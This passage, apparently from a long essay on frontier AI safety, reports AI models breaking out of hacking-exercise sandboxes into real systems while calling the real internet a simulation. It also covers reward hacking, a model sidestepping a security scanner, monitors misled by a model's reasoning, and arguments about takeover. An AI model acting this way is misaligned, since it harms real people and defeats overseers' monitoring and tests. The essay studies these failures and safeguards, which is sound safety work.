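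It is also harder to keep a general agent within its boundary than a self-driving car. A Waymo car may drive through a line of cones by mistake, but it does not look for a way onto a closed road. A model in a hacking exercise is supposed to look for ways around obstacles, and testers run such exercises thousands of times, so a model will probably find any gap in the boundary eventually.

Training can make this worse. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, a model may earn its reward by cheating, and it can carry the habit into other work. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems like this one. It also deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the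 eight ordinary models Anthropic tested ever did.

A list of forbidden actions cannot fully define the envelope either. OpenAI describes a model in internal use that worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. The company suspended internal use and began monitoring whole sessions as well as single actions.

The metal bridges failed because of effects their designers had no reason to check for, and this case was similar. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits, though it has now added one. Once engineers knew about buckling, they could calculate when it would threaten the next bridge, but no one has a list of the conditions that make a model reckless.

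### When a model thinks it is in a test

In the Claude incidents, two models behaved worse while describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. The usual fear about evaluation awareness is instead that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

Both effects fit one formula. Let *s* be the share of occasions on which a model concludes that it is in a test. Suppose it fails at rate *f*ₜ when it concludes this and at rate *f*ᵣ when it does not. Its overall failure rate is

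$$F=s f_t+(1-s)f_r$$

Testers want to know *F* in ordinary use, but they measure it in tests, where *s* is usually much higher. Suppose two models each conclude that they are in a test in 90% of tests and 1% of real uses. The first never fails when it thinks it is in a test and fails 10% of the time otherwise. The second fails 10% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and never fails otherwise.

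| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves badly only when it thinks the situation is real | 1% | 9.9% |
| Behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a test | 9% | 0.1% |

A developer who trusted the test results would release the wrong model. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the 1% and the 9% more precisely.

In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the systems as real and the people as bots or actors.

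These models appear to fit the second row of the table, and they were right that these tests were simulations. That would be reassuring if they could also reliably recognise the real world, but Mythos 5 and the research model failed to do so for hours. Even at the 0.1% error rate in the table, a million sessions would produce 1,000 failures.

Anthropic suspects that training encourages the mistake. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may assume it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was not real. It was right about that, but training did little to penalize the excuse.

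### Whether the belief changes the behaviour

Evaluation awareness would matter less if a model acted the same way whether or not it believed it was in a test. Anthropic checked this by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there. The results differed between models.

Mythos 5's stated belief about whether the internet was real had surprisingly little effect on its actions. Just before it committed to publishing the package, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without that evidence, it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays. Only telling it outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22%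 of replays.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, and more evidence that the company was real did not change how often it acted against it. A notice that access was not permitted cut that rate from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had apparently treated the real company as part of the exercise.

The research model's behavior depended heavily on whether its reasoning treated the situation as real. It always stopped the attack when investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped it when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

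Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for its actions than the reason for them. But these replays began partway through an attack, and the models tended to continue whatever they were already doing. The belief might have had more effect at the start, so the experiments don't show that evaluation awareness is harmless.

### More realistic tests, internal states and monitoring

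One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic is adding longer tests, impossible tasks and tests with several agents. But simulations are hard to make realistic. In Anthropic's, a language model writes the messages from the supposed people, and the model under test may notice. The four break-ins happened on the real internet, which made them more realistic than any of these tests but also meant that they harmed people.

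Making a test more realistic can therefore make the model harder to contain. In a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access for a test and took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic. An offline sandbox would have prevented those actions, but it would also have given the model another clue that it was in a test.

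Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 had written in 234 of its actions that its environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. This suggests that the model may have had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive on its own.

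Monitoring a model during use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, because the situation is real, but it takes considerable extra computing. OpenAI's system checks a model's reasoning and internal state, and adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic ran the records of the Mythos 5 incident through an AI monitor that reviews actions after they happen. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it followed Mythos 5's reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In tests on three incidents, Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the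 behaviour in all three, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

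## Institutions that stand in for theory in frontier AI

Inspectors made steamboat boilers safer without a full theory of boilers, and regulators approve drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows. Companies and governments are now building similar institutions for frontier AI. By late 2026 a few outsiders could read a developer's safety argument, work in its offices and publish much of what they found, but they could not stop the developer from releasing a model.

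### A safety case, claim by claim

A safety case breaks a large claim, such as "this model is safe enough for its stated use", into smaller claims that evidence can support. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before AI developers did. When nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does, most of the evidence has to come from testing and monitoring it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is checking four such claims at OpenAI. The claims concern *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the claims from OpenAI's announcement.

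1. *Training did not incentivise subversion.* Apollo can examine selected training data, saved versions of the model and records of what OpenAI changed during training. A drug trial would use a comparison group, which here would mean training a second model in the same way but without the suspect tasks. Researchers can do this with small models, but a developer can hardly repeat its largest training run as a control.
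2. *Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.* In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected how models behaved.
3. *Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* OpenAI's staff use the models for real work, so this evidence does not depend on a realistic test. But it includes only the attempts that someone noticed.
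4. *Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* Without this, a clean record of internal use means little.

A clean record is weaker evidence when monitors miss attempts, just as it is when the model recognises tests. By the rule of three, a million clean sessions give an upper bound on the rate of attempts of about 1 in 330,000 if the monitors catch every attempt, and about 1 in 33,000 if they catch a tenth. A detection rate that low is realistic, since Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its break-in.

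Reviewers have tested one argument of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

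METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The written argument was useful because METR could point to the step that failed, but the best evidence came from outside the report, partly from people using the model after its release.

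### The objection that safety cases assume a frozen system

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Testers often have no correct answer to compare the model's output with, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before, which may never have been certified either. If a hospital builds a service on another company's model, the company may also change the model without notice, leaving the hospital with a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

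Lee and colleagues accept that engineers already write safety cases for systems with uncertain risks and changing conditions of use. They propose keeping a safety case up to date by linking its claims to live measurements. This helps only if someone measures what changed. OpenAI did not require its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to pass a test for flattery, so a continuously updated case would probably have shown nothing wrong with it.

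They also propose a registry in which government agencies could store and compare verified cases. This registry would mostly store arguments that systems are safe, unlike a boiler code, which stores lessons from boilers that exploded. The registry would be more useful if it also recorded which arguments later turned out to be wrong.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this inference no longer holds, because people work under time pressure and an AI model can write a coherent document that no human has really understood.

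One proposal is to assess how well the person making a decision understands four things: the decision, why it was framed that way, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these, which gives 20 combinations to test. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

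A separate document examines the safety argument, including its "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the decision. One example is Heyman's assumption that stone has unlimited strength. It is harmless in a cathedral because the stresses are low, and an engineer can check the stresses. It is much harder to check whether a simplification about an AI model is close enough.

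Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. One challenge they raised was code already in shipped products, which would presumably stay there after the company shut the agent down. They also found that such a company needs a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers do not currently supply.

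The tests were designed for the decision-maker but never given to one, so nobody knows how well they work. An executive could also pass all 20 and still approve a dangerous model, because someone can understand an argument about a model without having a theory of it. The list of things not understood may be the most useful part, because it would make it harder for an executive to claim afterwards that nobody had known about a gap.

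### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, who use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on narrower terms.

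| Assessor | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and some internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

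METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this is close to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and outside researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*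 (2026)).

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the model that got out of OpenAI's training environment in September was a research model. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public.

The companies have reasons for these limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's tests do not work, since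 outsiders may be relying on those tests.

Some critics object to the whole arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR risks its reputation if it is wrong, whereas a British boiler insurer had to pay when it misjudged a boiler. METR also has no equivalent of the insurer's power to refuse to insure a bad boiler.

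### What happened when METR assessed Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test of embedded assessment so far. The speedup matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to check each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewing Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examining internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

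METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times. The study compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with a group doing the same research without AI, so METR could only guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

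METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing the information could increase the risk the report is meant to reduce. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

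METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a redacted report that looks complete, because readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. A drug regulator also keeps company secrets, but it can refuse to approve a drug, whereas METR could only publish its conclusions.

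The access revealed uncertainty that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

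In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report alone gave readers little reason to suspect this.

Even with full access, auditors need standard claims to check and settled methods for checking them. An accountant can audit a confidential ledger because other accountants agree on how to add it up. The study of how people might lose control of AI has neither standard claims nor settled methods, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks researchers cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

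### Incident reports

Several laws now require developers to report serious failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

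A deadline does not help until someone recognises the incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but did not understand how much it mattered until an audit in July.

The definitions also leave out many near misses. California's definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Claude break-ins might not have qualified, because nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A boiler insurer would have wanted to know about comparable near misses, such as a badly corroded boiler that had not yet exploded.

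California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This may encourage companies to report honestly, but it also keeps other developers from learning quickly. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own, and it might not have looked if OpenAI had reported only to the state. Anthropic also published the number of test runs it had searched, so readers could calculate an incident rate. A regulator that receives only reports of failures cannot calculate a rate, and the same is true of reports of drug reactions.

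### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The FDA has a partial solution for software that keeps changing. Since the end of 2022, US law has let it approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what harm the changes could do. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

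Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its update plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. By approving the plan, the FDA approves an operating envelope for updates, and the company needs its permission for any other change.

Companies usually run these tests on stored scans, without randomly assigning patients to the old or new version and comparing their recovery, as a trial would. A company could also keep retraining until an update passed by luck. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts.

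The approach works best for a device with one stated use and answers that doctors can check. A general AI model has too many uses for such a plan to cover, but developers could write one for a narrower product, such as an assistant that only summarises medical records.

### The power to refuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They add that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later, so voluntary assessment may be a first step.

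Some governments have gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine those that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. China comes closer to licensing, because companies must register public generative AI services with the authorities before launch, although the required tests largely concern prohibited content. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

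Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. Opponents worry that it would delay useful products and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Licensing is also difficult because officials need a test on which to base a refusal, like the pressure test that steamboat inspectors used from 1852.

No similar test exists for whether a model is aligned. A licensing office could first check simpler things, such as whether a developer can halt a running model within a stated time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to name the person who can stop a system and to show that the stop has worked, either in use or in a test that outsiders observed. A laboratory that has done neither should say so publicly. Shutdown seems a sensible place to start because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September.

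## Whether frontier AI can be made safe by trial and error

A company that can reliably stop a model can learn from its mistakes, as long as no single mistake is too large to recover from. The last of the five proposed conditions of safety is that the stakes of each failure are low, and this is probably the condition that people who write about AI disagree about most. Some expect AI to follow earlier technologies, whose users had accidents, found the causes and made changes. Others think a sufficiently capable AI could cause a failure that leaves nobody able to make changes.

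### What it costs to learn a failure rate

Suppose that an AI agent fails badly either once in 1,000 uses or once in 10,000, and testers want to find out which. They could demand 3,000 uses without a failure, but even the safer agent would have a 26% chance of failing that test. A fairer test is to run 6,300 uses and accept the agent if it fails no more than twice. If μ is the expected number of failures, the chance of passing is about

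$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}\right)$$

For the more dangerous agent μ is 6.3, and it passes 5% of the time. For the safer one μ is 0.63, and it passes 97% of the time. The testers can stop at the third failure, since the agent has then failed the test. The price of the answer depends on what one failure costs:

| Cost of one failure | If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
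|---|---|---|
| One life | about 3 lives | about 0.6 lives |
| 1,000 lives | about 2,900 lives | about 600 lives |
| Nobody can recover from it | 99.8% chance that it happens | 47% chance that it happens |

If a million people each used the agent once, about 1,000 would die at the higher rate and about 100 at the lower rate. About three deaths to find out which rate is right could be acceptable for a very useful agent, and people accept similar losses for new drugs. In the last row, the test has almost a 50% chance of causing the disaster even if the agent is the safer kind.

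A longer test creates more chances for an unrecoverable failure. For the chance of such a failure over a million uses to be no more than 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million uses. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million uses without a failure, which is 300 times the number planned.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share its faults, so many of them can fail at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each use a copy of the same model to handle orders, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail every day and somebody notices within the week.

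Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared fault, which appears only when something affects all the shops at once, such as a change in the tax rules. Nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 shops fail on the other day. The average number of failures is the same, but the largest loss is far bigger. There is also a 69% chance that the first year passes without a failure. That year contains 3.65 million days of use, counting each shop separately, but only 365 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 120, not 1 in 1.2 million.

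Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they receive different requests and instructions. The flattery in GPT-4o was fairly close to the second case, since one update changed the model for hundreds of millions of people within two days.

### The argument for learning in use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for trial and error in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes are costly. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than two decades because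 developers could expand their use only as far as safety allowed.

On this view, an AI system has to behave well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. They want society to become more resilient, so that failures do less damage.

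Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. Similarly, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which.

Their argument about promotion depends on good behaviour in minor work predicting good behaviour in major work, which is the main point their opponents deny. Slow adoption also could not have prevented the harm when Claude models broke into real systems in 2026, because they did so during tests. Resilience is not yet in place, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called it the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

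Narayanan and Kapoor see shared faults as a reason to keep many models in use. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They therefore oppose confining powerful models to a few companies. More competition would help if rival models had different faults, but it would help less if developers trained them in similar ways. It could also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed.

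Developers defend gradual release on similar grounds. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, and people have time to respond. But a small increase in capability can cause a new kind of failure, as a small increase in span did in some metal bridges.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI by its accuracy, because it already accepts accurate tools that nobody can explain. Lithium is one example. But accuracy can be hard to measure. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Someone who understood how the tool reached its answers might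 have caught this, but a proper trial in hospitals would have caught it too. London's argument therefore seems right for a tool that does one task and puts one patient at risk at a time, as long as someone measures its accuracy in real use. It doesn't extend easily to an agent that can attempt almost anything.

### A failure that allows no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement, they argue that testing cannot prevent this. Developers can safely test only an AI that has no realistic chance of taking over, and no test can reproduce the situation of an AI that does have that chance, which is the one that has to be safe.

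They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of the country. He knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour proves little. Developers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but they would learn only about AIs that are easy to trick. A good theory of how AI minds work might let developers predict from such tests how an AI would behave when it really could seize power, but nobody has one. If developers relied on a poor theory, they could not repeat its first real test.

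Some critics accept that there may be only one decisive attempt but argue that earlier experiments can still teach us something about it. Capabilities may also grow gradually, so that the first AI able to take over is much like the last one that could not. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* replies with cases in which people had experience and still got no second chance. France spent years preparing for another German invasion. The German army advanced through a forest that the French had thought would delay it longer, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

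Another of its examples, the Viking 1 lander, bears on reversibility. NASA built the lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct faults on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. A company that relies on stopping or retraining a model has the same weakness if a fault affects its ability to do so. However, the company can test a shutdown far more often than NASA could test a lander on Mars.

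These examples show that experience can fail people when they get only one attempt, but not that AI will put them in that position. That depends on whether an AI could ever overpower everyone who opposed it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people using AI tools of their own could keep control. The examples also don't show that theory would be enough. NASA understood the physics of its Mars Observer probe very well and still lost it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that nobody should build an AI that powerful.

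### When testing hides the fault

Trial and error can also fail without a sudden disaster. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, lists several ways in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In one example, a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they write software that no longer reports its errors. Wentworth thinks companies do something similar when they train models on people's ratings, because the training corrects faults that people notice and favours faults they overlook.

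In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, but nobody asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. People could run a million of these generators safely and never find out, because the danger lies in a use that nobody tested. Trial and error also works poorly when people cannot measure what they want. A campaign can test what persuades a voter, but it can't test whether voting that way will give him the kind of society he wants.

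OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, fits Wentworth's argument about ratings. But users and staff noticed the flattery within three days, so training on ratings does not always hide a fault.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) accepts most of Wentworth's obstacles but not that they make success impossible. It imagines a cautious group improving an AI that mostly accepts correction, and estimates the chance that each obstacle ruins the project: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden faults, and 70% for confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

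$$0.75\times0.5\times0.3\approx 11\%$$

If the obstacles tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but never above 30%. These numbers are presented as guesses, and even this defence of trial and error concludes that the attempt would be reckless.

Wentworth answered that training can reward a model for appearing to search its own reasoning for bad intentions, but not for really doing so, and that faking the search may be easier. He thinks people who measure one thing as a sign of another usually misunderstand how the two are related. This is too strong as a general rule, because doctors successfully use the level of lithium in the blood to judge its effects in the brain. But doctors could check blood levels against what happened to earlier patients, whereas nobody can check whether a model's good behaviour predicts what it would do with real power until a model has that power.

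### Theory outside normal conditions

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that people can often manage without a theory under normal conditions but need one when they push a technology far beyond them. They give a possible reason why AI would behave differently there. In an idealised model of learning, the learner prefers a simple rule that is slightly wrong to a complicated rule that is right as long as roughly

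$$\frac{n}{\ln n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, Δλ is the extra complexity of the right rule, and Δℓ is how much worse the simple rule predicts each example. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, the learner keeps the simple rule until it has trained on about 117,000 examples. A shortcut like this could work on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. Companies don't train models in this idealised way, but a small experimental model also learned a simpler solution first and a more complex one later.

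Their historical evidence is mixed. They say engineers needed a deeper theory of heat to make high-pressure steam safe, but steamboat explosions became much rarer per mile while engineers still lacked that theory. Their other example, nuclear power, is more convincing.

In 1942, for example, the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. It had no containment building. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, attributes the reactor's safe operation to Fermi's theory.

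When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1 and the pile has a steady source of neutrons, activity levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source would produce alone, which is 10 times at *k* = 0.9 and 100 times at *k* = 0.99. Someone who had tested only small piles would have seen each one settle and might have expected the next to do the same, but the activity never settles if *k* is above 1.

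Fermi took the pile to *k* = 1.0006. At that value, activity doubles after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006}\approx 1{,}155$$

generations of splitting, which took about two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, up to a minute or so after the split. If *k* had risen about 0.65% above 1, the reaction would no longer have had to wait for them and would have grown too fast for anyone to stop. Fermi knew this. He announced in advance which movement of the control rod would make the activity climb without levelling off, let it double 14 times, to about 16,000 times its starting level, and shut the pile down.

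Theory can also be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy, because its designers thought one form of lithium would not react. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a surprise of this kind could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable, though it could not have destroyed humanity. Fermi's theory also came from experiments, most of them small enough to repeat safely. AI developers already run trials on weak models, but a similar approach would also require a theory that predicts how the models' behaviour changes as they become more capable, which developers do not have.

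### Whether evidence can keep up with the models

A model may be out of date before people have learned much from using it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

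This need not prevent people from learning about frequent, visible failures. ChatGPT's users could supply the 6,300 uses in the earlier example almost immediately. Slow harms are harder to learn about. The first safety problem with a new drug typically appears about four years after approval, and developers would certainly have replaced the model by then. Horizons would double 14 times in those four years if the trend continued, though nobody should expect it to last that long. A longer horizon also lets a model do more before a person checks its work, so an unnoticed failure may do more harm.

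The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors could shift any given horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

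Progress in real work looks slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of models' horizons, meaning the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google found. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If this is typical, people have more time to learn than METR's trend suggests.

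METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is reassuring about how soon AI could take over AI research, but it also means that people still have to design the tests while AI helps to produce new models faster. If Anthropic released models twice as often, in line with METR's estimate of its progress, each model would be in use for half as long before the next was released.

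### Present uses and the ones in dispute

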